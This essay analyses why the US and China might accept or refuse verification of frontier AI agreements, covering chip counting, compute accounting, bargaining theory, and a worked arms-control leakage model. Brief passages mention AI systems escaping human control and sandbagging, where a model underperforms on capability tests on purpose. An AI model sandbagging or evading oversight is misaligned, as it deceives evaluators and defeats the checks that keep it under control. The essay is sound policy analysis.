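# Why leaders and laggards in AI accept or refuse verification

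## What would be verified in frontier AI, and who is ahead?

Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose AI models and the work of building their successors. American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make the strongest models. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are some months behind. Unless companies are named, "leader" refers to the United States and "laggard" to China.

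Some governments and many people in the industry are now considering agreements that would limit this work. Their concerns include models that help people build weapons of mass destruction and AI systems that escape human control. In July 2026, according to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. But neither country wants to hold back alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a state that restrains itself while its rival does not may be at a strategic disadvantage, so it has reason to refuse any limit it cannot check.

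Verification is checking whether a party is keeping an agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, divides it by whether the inspected state has to help. In unilateral monitoring, a state photographs its rival's data centres from orbit, spies, or reads public records. Cooperative monitoring covers everything the inspected side must permit, such as site visits, reports, or devices on its chips. Verifying AI agreements depends heavily on cooperative monitoring, because a satellite can show that a data centre is running but not what it is computing. This dependence makes verification contentious, since the openness that proves compliance may also expose the inspected side to harm (the transparency–security trade-off).

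### What an inspector could check

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. Most verification proposals start with these chips because they are physical objects that someone has to make, sell and install, whereas algorithms and data are easy to copy and hide.

The simplest check is to count the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and leave cameras to make sure none are removed. Governments could start this immediately, but only if they let foreign inspectors into the buildings. Alternatively, timing a chip's signals to servers around the world could show its rough location without a visit, though anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the location.

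A count covers only the chips an inspector knows about. Baker and colleagues therefore separate accounting for what known data centres do from establishing that no hidden ones exist. Satellite images and power records help with large buildings but much less with small ones, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many places. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory onward to hunting for secret buildings. Tracking them requires access to manufacturers' and sellers' records.

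The size of a training run is harder to check, because inspectors need to know how the chips were used. One method is to account for the chips' available hours. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, which can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The operator hands over a log that accounts for 7 million of them, and inspectors re-run a sample of the logged jobs to check whether the log is accurate. If it is, only 200,000 chip-hours remain unexplained, far too few for a large forbidden run. Inspectors need the logs, some of the code and data, and a computer that both sides trust for the re-runs.

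Testing what a model can do is also difficult, because the inspector has to be sure that the tested model is the one the developer really uses. The developer doesn't want to hand over the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the inspector doesn't want to reveal the questions. A sealed computing environment that runs only code both sides have approved could keep the weights and the questions secret, although Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand an attack by a determined state. A low score also doesn't prove that a model is weak, because its developer may have made it underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

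Some models can be tested without the developer's permission. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro by loading it onto cloud servers. China has no such access to the best American models. It can pay to query them, as any customer can, but it doesn't see their weights.

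The people who signed the July letter worry most about the use of AI to do AI research, which is also what inspectors are least equipped to check. IFP recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures, but nobody has worked out a method. From the outside, an AI agent improving its successor looks much like one writing software for a customer, and both run on the same chips. To tell them apart, an inspector would probably have to read records of what the company asked its agents to do, which are among its most sensitive records.

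Few verification methods are ready. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. Staff interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers could begin sooner, though how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

### The gap in late 2026

The usual estimate of the American lead is seven months, from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many test results into a single score for each model. For each day since 2023, Epoch takes the best Chinese score and measures how long it has been since the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. At the end of 2025, the best Chinese models scored about 145. OpenAI's o3 had reached almost 147 in April of that year, so the gap was around eight months.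 The gap has ranged from four months to 14, the time between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the first Chinese model to beat it in May 2024. The newest models in the calculation date from December 2025, so seven months is an average of the recent past and only a rough guide to the present.

Later estimates are close to it. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. In October, former national security adviser Jake Sullivan described a lead of about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). In November, Dan Wang gave six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and later that month Ahmed (2026) gave up to nine in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

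Others see almost no gap. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3 percent in October, a record low. *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) takes the quoted words in its title from a Stanford report published in April. In July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) described a new model from Moonshot AI in much the same words.

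Much of the disagreement depends on which test is used. On a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 96 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 90 percent. On a private test that CAISI wrote itself, which asks models to rewrite software tools in another programming language, the scores were 78 and 44 percent. A gap of a few points on one test is therefore compatible with a gap of eight months between the two models. Similarly, Axios pointed to Kimi K3's high rank in one kind of coding, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. I would not entirely dismiss the optimists about China, however, because Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average in early 2026, and most of the strong Chinese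 models are open-weight.

The gap in computing power is much wider. In November 2026, Cottier and Bye compared Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*). Horinger has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity.

Cottier and Bye, who work for Epoch, estimated the computing power in the buildings without needing Huawei's cooperation. They bought satellite photographs, counted the cooling units on and around the buildings, and worked out how much heat the units could remove and hence how much electricity the computers inside could draw. They took water vapour over the cooling towers, and coloured smears where fans were turning, as signs that a building was in use. From estimates of Huawei's chip sales, they inferred that the buildings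 probably held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit.

The 90 percent interval for Horinger's computing power runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, a factor of almost four. Even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. So unilateral monitoring can establish who has more computing power, and roughly by how much, but not whether Huawei's chips were used over the summer to train a model or to serve customers.

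Comparing one pair of sites is also a poor way to compare two countries. Wang estimates that the United States has roughly seven times China's total computing capacity, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine times. Parrack thinks this is the advantage that matters. A rival could erase a few months' lead in research by stealing model weights, copying algorithms, or training its own models on the answers of American ones (known as distillation), but it can't copy a data centre.

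All the estimates of the gap in models cover only models the public can use. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. OpenAI cancelled a planned release in September 2026 over safety concerns, and that model appears in no public ranking. The true lead is longer than seven months if American companies are holding back more than Chinese ones, and shorter if a Chinese laboratory has a good model that it hasn't shown anyone. Outsiders can't tell which, and the two governments may not know much more about each other.

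### Why neither side can simply say how strong it is

"Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, is the classic account of what such ignorance does to negotiations. It starts from the puzzle of why two sides go to war when war harms both, so there should always be some settlement they both prefer to fighting.

Take two states, A and B, that dispute territory worth 100, and suppose that a war would cost each of them 10. If both believe that A would win with a probability of 60 percent, A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is better than war for both. Now suppose that A has a secret weapon and knows its real chance is 80 percent, while B thinks the odds are even. A will refuse anything under 70. B expects 50 − 10 = 40 from a war, so it will not let A have more than 60. No division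 satisfies both, even though a war would still cost each of them 10.

If A tells B about the weapon, B will discount the claim, because B knows a weak A would say the same thing to get a better deal. A could display the weapon, but then B might find a way to counter it. Each side has private information about its own strength and a reason to misstate it, so even honest statements aren't believed.

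Fearon gave a second reason that doesn't depend on secrets. A state that expects to be much stronger next year can't credibly promise today that it won't use its strength then, so its rival may prefer to fight now. (He also considered prizes that can't be divided, but thought them less important.) This second problem applies to AI too, since some people expect one side to gain a decisive lead, large or lasting enough to give it durable power over the other.

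The same logic applies to an agreement on AI, although it would divide up the right to build rather than a piece of land, and the alternative would be a race rather than a war. A leader that privately knows it is 18 months ahead will want much better terms than a laggard will grant if it thinks the gap is four months. The parties do describe themselves flatteringly. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched American models about two months old, while CAISI found that it matched models about eight months old. Developers everywhere like to publish the tests they do well on, so the difference isn't evidence of lying. CAISI fixed its list of tests before it saw the results, so there is good reason to trust its figure more. But CAISI belongs to the leader's government, and Chinese officials can't re-run its private tests, so Beijing has about as much reason to discount CAISI's figure as Washington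 has to discount DeepSeek's.

### Three separate things to accept or refuse

Inspectors could help by establishing facts that neither side can credibly state. Whether a government agrees to inspection depends a good deal on what it would be agreeing to, and people who argue about "accepting verification" often fail to distinguish the limit, the inspection that checks compliance, and the publication of the results.

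The rule to be verified could be a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train a model. Finke (2026) uses this example in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* and leaves the question of how to check it to others. The ceiling wouldn't stop progress, because better data and algorithms would keep improving models beneath it. Whether it would freeze the two sides' ranking depends on where negotiators set it and who was already near it. A laggard might welcome inspectors but reject the ceiling solely because it would keep the laggard behind.

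The inspection is the access the parties grant to check the rule. A leader could be willing to stay under a ceiling but object to letting a rival's engineers re-run samples of its training code. The same ceiling can be inspected in very different ways, from counting chips at a facility's entrance to putting a sensor on every server.

Inspectors might report to the rival government, an international body, or the public, and they might report all their measurements or only whether the site passed. A laggard that would accept a private finding of "compliant" may fear publication of its chip numbers and test scores. A leader whose lead is smaller than its rivals think would dislike publication just as much.

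These choices are partly linked. Baker and colleagues note that the parties could treat a refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a sign of a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. A government that turned inspectors away only to protect its trade secrets, or to hide how far behind it was, would then look the same as one that was cheating.

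## Why would a state refuse inspection of a deal it wants?

Governments that turn inspectors away look as if they are cheating, and some are, but a government that would keep its word might also refuse. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2019), explains why. It applies Fearon's puzzle about war to weapons. Two rivals that spend heavily on arms could in principle agree on the balance they would reach anyway and save the money. The world spent about 2.2 percent of its output on armed forces in 2016, yet agreements to limit arms are rare.

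Coe and Vaynman think fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for why arms deals fail, can't be enough. A state can't easily prove its resolve, but it can prove that it isn't building a weapon by letting its rival inspect. If the rival can inspect often enough, it will spot cheating straight away and won't need to trust anyone. Fear of cheating therefore leaves open why states refuse inspection.

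A state may refuse inspection because of leakage, meaning the useful information inspectors gain beyond whether the state is keeping the rules. Inspectors who come to check that a base holds no banned missiles also see its defences and whatever else is there. If that knowledge would help the inspectors' government in a later war or arms race, a state can want the deal, intend to comply, and still refuse the inspection.

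### The players and their moves

The model has two states. One of them, the inspected side, could build up its arms. The other, the monitor, wants to prevent that. They also disagree about something they can divide, such as territory or influence, which is worth 1 in every round of the game. The rounds go on indefinitely, and each counts for a little less than the one before. A round goes like this:

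1. The monitor chooses between conflict and an offer to divide the round's value. Conflict can mean an invasion, air strikes, sanctions or an arms build-up of the monitor's own. Coe and Vaynman treat these alike, because each is costly and each protects the monitor's relative power. Conflict ends the game.
2. The inspected side opens itself to monitoring or stays closed, and then accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection also leads to conflict.
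3. After accepting, the inspected side decides whether to pay for an attempt at arming, which works with some fixed probability. If it works, everyone knows at once, and from then on the monitor has to make better offers. If it fails, the inspected side can try again next round.
4. Before its next offer, the monitor may pick up a sign of the attempt. The chance of this is higher if the inspected side is open. The monitor never gets a false alarm.

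In an agreement on frontier AI, "arming" would be training a model that the agreement forbids, and "conflict" would usually be an all-out race.

Without a deal, the inspected side stays closed and tries to arm in every round, and the monitor either tolerates this or resorts to conflict. The online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* points out that the inspected side stays closed because openness would weaken it in a conflict, not to hide its arming, which the monitor already knows about. A refusal to open up is therefore poor evidence about what a state is doing inside.

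In a deal, the monitored side agrees not to arm and the monitor makes more generous offers in return. Some deals work even if the monitored side refuses inspection, because satellites, spies and intercepted messages reveal enough to deter cheating. The more tempting cheating is, the better this surveillance has to be. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, since one hidden bomb matters much more when there should be none. Warships are easier to limit this way than cyber weapons with a similar impact, because warships are large and easy to recognize.

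### The two conditions for an open deal

When unilateral monitoring falls short, the inspected side has to let the monitor in. Coe and Vaynman's Proposition 3 gives two conditions that such a deal must satisfy. Write T for the total value of the game, δ for the discount factor, k for the cost of an attempt at arming and λ for its chance of success. Let t be the openness of the inspected side, measured as the chance that the monitor notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. X and Y are what conflict would be worth to the monitor and the inspected side after inspectors have been in. N is the inspected side's value once armed, and Y₀ is its value if it shuts the inspectors out and the deal collapses. When the alternative to a deal is conflict, the compliance condition is:

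δ[λ + t(1 − λ)](T − X − Y) ≥ δλ(N − Y) − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat secretly, which is the chance that arming works, multiplied by the gain over being punished, minus the cost of arming. The left-hand side is what the cheat stands to lose. T − X − Y is the value that conflict would destroy and the deal saves, so it is the most the monitor can offer as a reward for good behaviour. The inspected side loses the reward if its arming succeeds, because everyone then sees it, or if the monitor catches the attempt first.

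The safety condition is:

1 + δX + δ[λN + (1 − λ)Y₀] − k ≤ T

Either side can walk out. The monitor can start a conflict using what its inspectors have learned, which is worth δX. The inspected side can expel the inspectors and then begin to arm, which is worth δ[λN + (1 − λ)Y₀] − k. A deal has to give each side at least as much as walking out would, and the two sides have only T to share. The 1 is there because the inspected side can keep the current round's offer before it walks out.

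The refusal comes from the safety condition. The monitor may sincerely promise not to exploit what it learns, but once it has learned enough, it gains more by breaking the promise than by keeping it. The inspected state expects this and won't allow that much access. This is the commitment problem from Fearon's account of war, except that here inspection itself makes the monitor stronger.

### A worked example

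The numbers below are invented for illustration and do not come from Coe and Vaynman. The discount factor is 0.9, so the total value of the game is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An attempt to arm lowers the inspected side's payoff by 0.1 and succeeds with probability 0.3. Without cooperation, the monitor notices an attempt with probability 0.2. Conflict is worth 5 to the monitor and 3 to the inspected side, so it destroys 2 of the total 10. Once armed, the inspected side could secure 7.

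Suppose first that there is no deal. The inspected side would try to arm every round, which is worth 4.84 to it even if the monitor offers it nothing. The monitor won't accept less than the 5 it could get from conflict. Together they need at least 9.84, but the expected losses from arming leave only 9.73 to share. So conflict follows, and the monitor gets 5 and the inspected side 3. Both would gain from any deal that saved the 2 lost in conflict.

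A closed deal doesn't work with these numbers. At t = 0.2, the expected loss from cheating is 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) × 2 = 0.79. The temptation is larger, at 0.9 × 0.3 × (7 − 3) − 0.1 = 0.98, so the inspected side would cheat, and the monitor knows it.

If the inspected side opens up and inspectors learn only whether it is arming, the expected loss from cheating rises with t and exceeds the temptation at about t = 0.35. The safety condition adds up to 9.18, below the limit of 10. A deal therefore works even though the monitor still misses nearly two-thirds of unfinished attempts.

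Coe and Vaynman prove in Corollary 2 that, without leakage, some level of openness short of perfect always supports a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. Suppose the inspected side could arm quickly and decisively, while the monitor could respond only slowly. Under perfect monitoring, the monitor would detect cheating immediately and respond as fast as it would have without a deal, so the cheater would gain nothing extra from having made one. The deal weakens neither side and saves both the cost of the contest. The proof relies on rounds being short, so that an attempt to arm rarely succeeds within a single round. Fear of cheating therefore can't by itself explain why rivals fail to agree.

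Leakage changes the result. If each unit of openness t above the starting 0.2 shifts an amount m of conflict value from the inspected side to the monitor, conflict is worth 5 + m(t − 0.2) to the monitor and 3 − m(t − 0.2) to the inspected side.

With m = 1, the compliance condition requires t of about 0.39, and the safety condition holds up to complete openness, where its total is 9.90. At t = 0.5, for example, the monitor needs at least 5.3 and the inspected side needs about 4.5 to stay honest, so a split of 5.4 and 4.6 suits both.

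With m = 3, deterring the inspected side from cheating requires a level of openness, t, of at least 0.62. At that level, inspections would shift 1.25 of conflict value to the monitor, and the safety condition would add up to 10.31, which is more than there is to share. The safety condition allows t of at most 0.50, and at 0.50 the inspected side would still cheat. No level of openness meets both conditions (Corollary 3), even though conflict still destroys a value of 2 and both sides want to avoid it. Negotiating the details of access therefore doesn't help.

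| Leakage rate m | Lowest t that deters cheating | Highest t that is safe | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.39 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.66 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.50 | No |

The window closes at m of about 2.6. Leakage narrows it from both ends. It lowers the ceiling by making openness more dangerous. It also raises the floor, because a monitor that would do better in a conflict has to keep more of the total, which leaves less to reward the inspected side for complying.

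### When one side is more exposed than the other

In a real agreement between the United States and China, each state would both inspect and be inspected. Coe and Vaynman's main model lets only one state arm, but in the appendix they extend it to two and find that no deal exists if the trade-off between transparency and security is too severe for either side.

Applying the example to each side in turn shows why. Suppose that inspections harm one side by m = 1 and the other by m = 2, and that negotiators propose identical inspections with t = 0.8. The less exposed side can accept this, but the more exposed side can't go above 0.66, so it refuses terms that look fair. The two could still agree on a level between 0.46 and 0.66. If the more exposed side has m = 3, however, no common level exists. Inspecting that side less doesn't solve the problem either, because checking its behaviour takes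 t = 0.62.

Treating the two-sided case as two copies of the one-sided example makes a deal look slightly more likely than it is. The value saved by avoiding conflict has to reward both sides for complying, so each gets a smaller reward than in the one-sided game. The appendix also suggests that mutual exposure doesn't cancel out, even though each side learns the other's secrets. A side that means to break the deal would expel the other's inspectors before attacking, and would keep what it had learned.

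A state that refuses equal inspections may be just as honest as its rival and want the deal just as much, but have more to lose from the same visit.

### What makes an inspection leak

The trade-off is more severe for some limits than for others. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the nuclear material for bombs with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Producing the material is slow, takes a few large plants and is hard to disguise. Making the bomb is quick and small-scale, can look like ordinary explosives testing, and could happen at any of many military bases. To be equally sure of compliance with the second ban, inspectors would have to visit far more sites, and more sensitive ones.

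Whether a state accepts inspection also depends on what other secrets it keeps at the same site. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. Critics called this a gap in the deal. Coe and Vaynman reply that access to the bases might have given the United States a list of targets, and that Iran would probably not have signed a deal that required it.

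Inspections also reveal more about some states than others. In a country with a free press, where civilian companies own the relevant sites, inspectors find little that outsiders couldn't have learned anyway. But if the government controls the press and the army runs the factories, an inspection may expose the condition of the economy, corruption, or disloyalty among officers.

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe note that nearly every technology has both civilian and military uses, so being "dual use" can't explain why states manage to limit some weapons and not others. They explain the difference with two other features of the technology.

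Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether the military version is developed and produced differently, whether armed forces deploy it in recognisable ways, and how quickly someone could convert the civilian version to military use. When the two uses are hard to tell apart, the monitor has to look more closely to be confident, so a deal needs a higher t in the example.

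Integration is how widely a technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy, which depends on how many tasks it can do and how little each extra use costs. Inspecting a widely used technology also reveals information about other things that rely on it, because it sits next to other equipment and other products share its design. An inspector at a drone factory who is only looking for armed drones will also learn how the company builds its power systems, and may learn how many military drones the country could produce in a war. The same inspection therefore reveals more when a technology is more integrated, so m is higher.

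Vaynman and Volpe applied these two measures to 24 weapon technologies and examined 29 episodes. They describe technologies that scored badly on both as being in a "dead zone" for arms control, and place five cases there: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since the 1950s and space technology since about 1970. Of these, only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has never had a working verification system.

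Nuclear technology is a useful contrast because inspecting it reveals little about the rest of a country's military. Inspectors do have to go inside, since a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. But nuclear technology has only a few uses, mostly in isolated places, and an inspector at a reactor learns almost nothing about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Moscow would use international inspectors for industrial espionage in nuclear technology, but they raised no security concerns beyond the civil nuclear programme. States could accept very intrusive inspections because any damage from spying would be limited to one industry.

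The pattern fits the theory, but there are only five cases, and Vaynman and Volpe did the scoring themselves. Biotechnology and space changed category as the technology developed, and prospects for agreement worsened as their scores did. This lends some support to the argument, but it also shows that a technology's classification may not be permanent.

### Data centres

Vaynman and Volpe concluded in 2023 that AI would fall into the dead zone, and they repeated this conclusion in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). They argue that military and civilian AI look virtually identical from outside, so a monitor would need access to internal systems and code. That access could expose algorithms, training data and how a government uses its models. They reject an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy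 Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, because AI is not isolated the way nuclear power is.

The evidence for integration has grown since then. In May 2026, Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Pentagon had approved AI from eight companies for networks that carry secret and more highly classified data. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) reports that the most restricted of these networks hold top-secret and other critical national security information. This doesn't show that classified work runs in the same buildings as the companies' commercial training, and the rules for such networks are meant to keep the two apart. But the military and commercial models may be closely related, so an inspector who studied how a commercial model was trained and where it fails might learn something about the weaknesses of a military one.

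Inspecting a data centre could expose several kinds of secrets. Baker and colleagues list model weights, algorithms and the data of users, who may be anywhere in the world and are not parties to any agreement. *Proving the Negative* (2026), by Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, adds what a monitor could infer from how the site operates. Daley imagines a rule requiring both countries to declare every training run above a certain size. To check compliance, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, usage records, network traffic and details of how the chips are connected. These could reveal how fast a country can mobilise computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and how a leading laboratory organises its work.

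In the worked example, m is fixed, but Daley's argument implies that it grows. Better analytical tools help a monitor catch violations, but they also help it draw other conclusions from the same records, which it can keep until the tools improve. A laboratory's summary reports might reveal how often it runs experiments, and a pattern of outages might show how reliable its chips are. A country that fears this will hand over less. Its rival will then be less certain about compliance and will ask for more.

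I think the dead-zone verdict is too sweeping, because it concerns limits on military AI. Telling a military model from a civilian one may well be hopeless, but a ceiling on computing power doesn't require it, since it applies to everyone's training runs, whatever their purpose. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar possibility for tanks and other military vehicles between the world wars. Governments could have limited the manufacture of all motor vehicles, which would have been easier to check than a limit on military ones, but they would have had to give up cars and lorries. A ceiling on AI training has a milder version of the same drawback, because it holds back commercial models along with the dangerous ones.

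Even with a general ceiling, inspectors would still have to tell forbidden computing from permitted computing, and the difficulty depends heavily on the type of rule. Counting the chips in large buildings resembles checking uranium plants, because the sites are big and few, and inspectors don't need access to the code. Enforcing a rule against using AI agents for AI research is more like enforcing a ban on assembling bombs, because the work can be done at any site and the proof is in the company's own records. The model's results suggest that a deal on chips is much more likely than a deal on research.

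How much an inspection exposes also depends on its method. Baker and colleagues describe sensors that measure a server's power use and devices that intercept the data passing between chips. Data traffic reveals more about what the chips are doing, but inspecting it also comes much closer to exposing secrets. Engineers are trying to avoid this trade-off, for instance with a sealed device that checks the traffic and reports only whether it matches what the operator declared. Harack and colleagues' optimism about data centres rests partly on a scheme that uses narrow-purpose hardware of this kind. If such hardware works, t can rise while m stays low, and Vaynman and Volpe's assumption that verification means disclosure will be wrong for at least some rules.

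But nobody has shown that it works against a determined state. Daley calls the claim that it does a conjecture, and Baker and colleagues say that most of the devices still have to be built or tested under attack. Until then, both governments would base their decisions on the leakage they fear rather than the leakage that would occur, and intelligence agencies are expected to assume the worst.

### What the model leaves out

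The model has no variable for being ahead or behind. Relative strength enters only through the conflict values, the gain from arming and the amount of leakage, and Coe and Vaynman make no claim about how these differ between a leader and a laggard. Either could have the larger m, since a leader may have more valuable secrets and a laggard may have weaknesses it can't safely reveal.

The worked example also leaves out bluffing. Both sides know all the numbers from the start, and the monitor can be unsure only about whether the inspected side is arming. A state that benefits when its rival overestimates its strength would lose that advantage if inspected, in addition to any losses in the example.

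Coe and Vaynman also assume that what inspectors reveal never helps the inspected state, because the state would already have published anything that did. This is reasonable for missiles that can be shown in a parade, but less so for AI, where rivals discount each other's published test scores. If a trusted inspector confirmed DeepSeek's scores, Beijing might gain. The model therefore probably understates the appeal of inspection in some cases.

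The model is probably also too optimistic about how quickly cheating would be discovered. It assumes that everyone learns immediately when a state succeeds in arming, because the newly armed state wants to use its power as leverage. But a company that had trained a forbidden AI system could keep it in-house for months and use it to speed up its own research, with nothing visible outside. The monitor would then have to catch the attempt while it was under way, which would require closer inspection and so leak more information.

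Coe and Vaynman take for granted that both sides can gain from a bargain if they can find a safe way to check it. Daley states this assumption, but would drop it if the leader could expect a decisive lead. The leader would then have no reason to join even a scheme of mutual warning, however little the inspectors saw.

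## What does each side risk and gain by being inspected?

Inspections would reveal methods in American laboratories that China could copy and shortages in Chinese data centres that Washington could make worse. Each government would also learn about the other, but either could lose any advantage it gets from being overestimated.

### The leader's methods

Computing power aside, a seven-month lead consists largely of know-how, such as which data to train on, how to keep thousands of chips working together for months, and which promising ideas don't work. Inspectors could learn some of this without copying any files. Engineers who re-ran a company's training jobs to check its logs would see what it was trying. If they learned that it had dropped an approach, their own laboratories could skip testing it.

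Followers copy leaders when they can. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of distilling its Claude models through thousands of accounts and millions of exchanges, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). If the accusation is right, they did this with only the access that customers have. Inspectors who could see logs and code could learn much more.

The leader's risk, though, depends on how much inspectors would add to what China can already get. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), calls security at Western laboratories "shockingly lax". Hendrycks and Khoja, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), say that well-resourced states can get information from most of them. If so, the leader's leakage rate, m in the worked example, may be lower than its officials assume, because Chinese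 intelligence may already have some of what an inspector would see. This argument weakens as the laboratories tighten their security.

Companies own most of these secrets and may object to inspectors even if their government doesn't. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2025). AI companies compete with one another as well as with China, and an inspectorate would hold secrets from all of them. They also have reason to be careful about what their own government sees. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic responded by shutting off access to them for everyone. Axios suggests that American companies may now be wary of showing off their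 strongest models.

### A lead that the rival can see

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and combine them into attacks, and gave it only to selected partners. Officials in Beijing worried that someone would turn it against China, according to OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*. A Chinese security analyst quoted in Anthropic's *2028* (2026) compared China to a fighter still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. In June a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai promised a Chinese model as good as Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Z.ai would have tried to catch up anyway, so the episode is better evidence of alarm than of a crash programme. But if inspectors reported that American companies had something stronger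 in reserve, Beijing would probably spend more on AI.

A rival might also try to stop the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to threaten sabotage against any rival that is turning an AI lead into lasting dominance. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

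Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state that alone had AI scientists far better than human ones could develop new weapons faster than anyone else, perhaps including some that undermined nuclear deterrence. Its rivals couldn't trust a promise not to use them. They also couldn't count on having years to react, because once AI systems do AI research without human help, a lead of a few months might grow until nobody could close it. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that sabotage is feasible, because frontier data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes this kind of standoff as a possible default between AI powers, with sabotage options ranging from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centres.

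If this is right, inspection could endanger a leader by showing its rival when the lead was becoming a threat. But secrecy may be no safer. Arnold imagines that American analysts see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a dash to superintelligence, and set off a sabotage plan. Each side may also think the other is about to strike, and so strike first. Inspection would lower these risks if the leader had made less progress than its rival feared, and raise them if the leader had made more.

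Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether either country could get a decisive lead when the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could change this quickly. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American think tank, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because a state loses its programme whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, also think it unclear whether a decisive lead is possible, since its holder would have to be safe from nuclear retaliation. But they point out that a rival need only believe in the threat of such a lead to act on it. The researchers they cite disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack is, and the debate so far rests on reasoning about incentives.

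A leader that declared its large training runs in advance would also lose surprise, because everyone else would have time to prepare. For a model like Mythos, surprise matters most in the first months, before other countries have repaired the flaws it can find. Anthropic likewise argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into American infrastructure.

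### What the leader would learn

Washington learns much of what it knows about Chinese AI without giving anything in return, because Chinese developers publish their models' weights. That may not last. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that Chinese laboratories seemed to be withholding their best models, although Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 two months later. The United States would gain more from inspecting Chinese laboratories if they published less.

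However, inspectors would need fairly deep access to be useful. Arnold recounts that DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials of both the Biden and the Trump administrations in January 2025. DeepSeek had built it with far less money and equipment than American companies were using, partly by improving its algorithms. Inspectors who only counted chips would also have been surprised. To anticipate a similar advance, they would need to look at code and experiments, the access American companies would least like to grant in return.

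Talks can reveal a country's weaknesses even without inspections. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an audience in July 2026 that dialogue with China shows Americans how it is developing AI, where it is succeeding and failing, and what its vulnerabilities are. She also spoke of exploiting those vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). A Chinese official who read her remarks would have good reason to be wary of inspectors.

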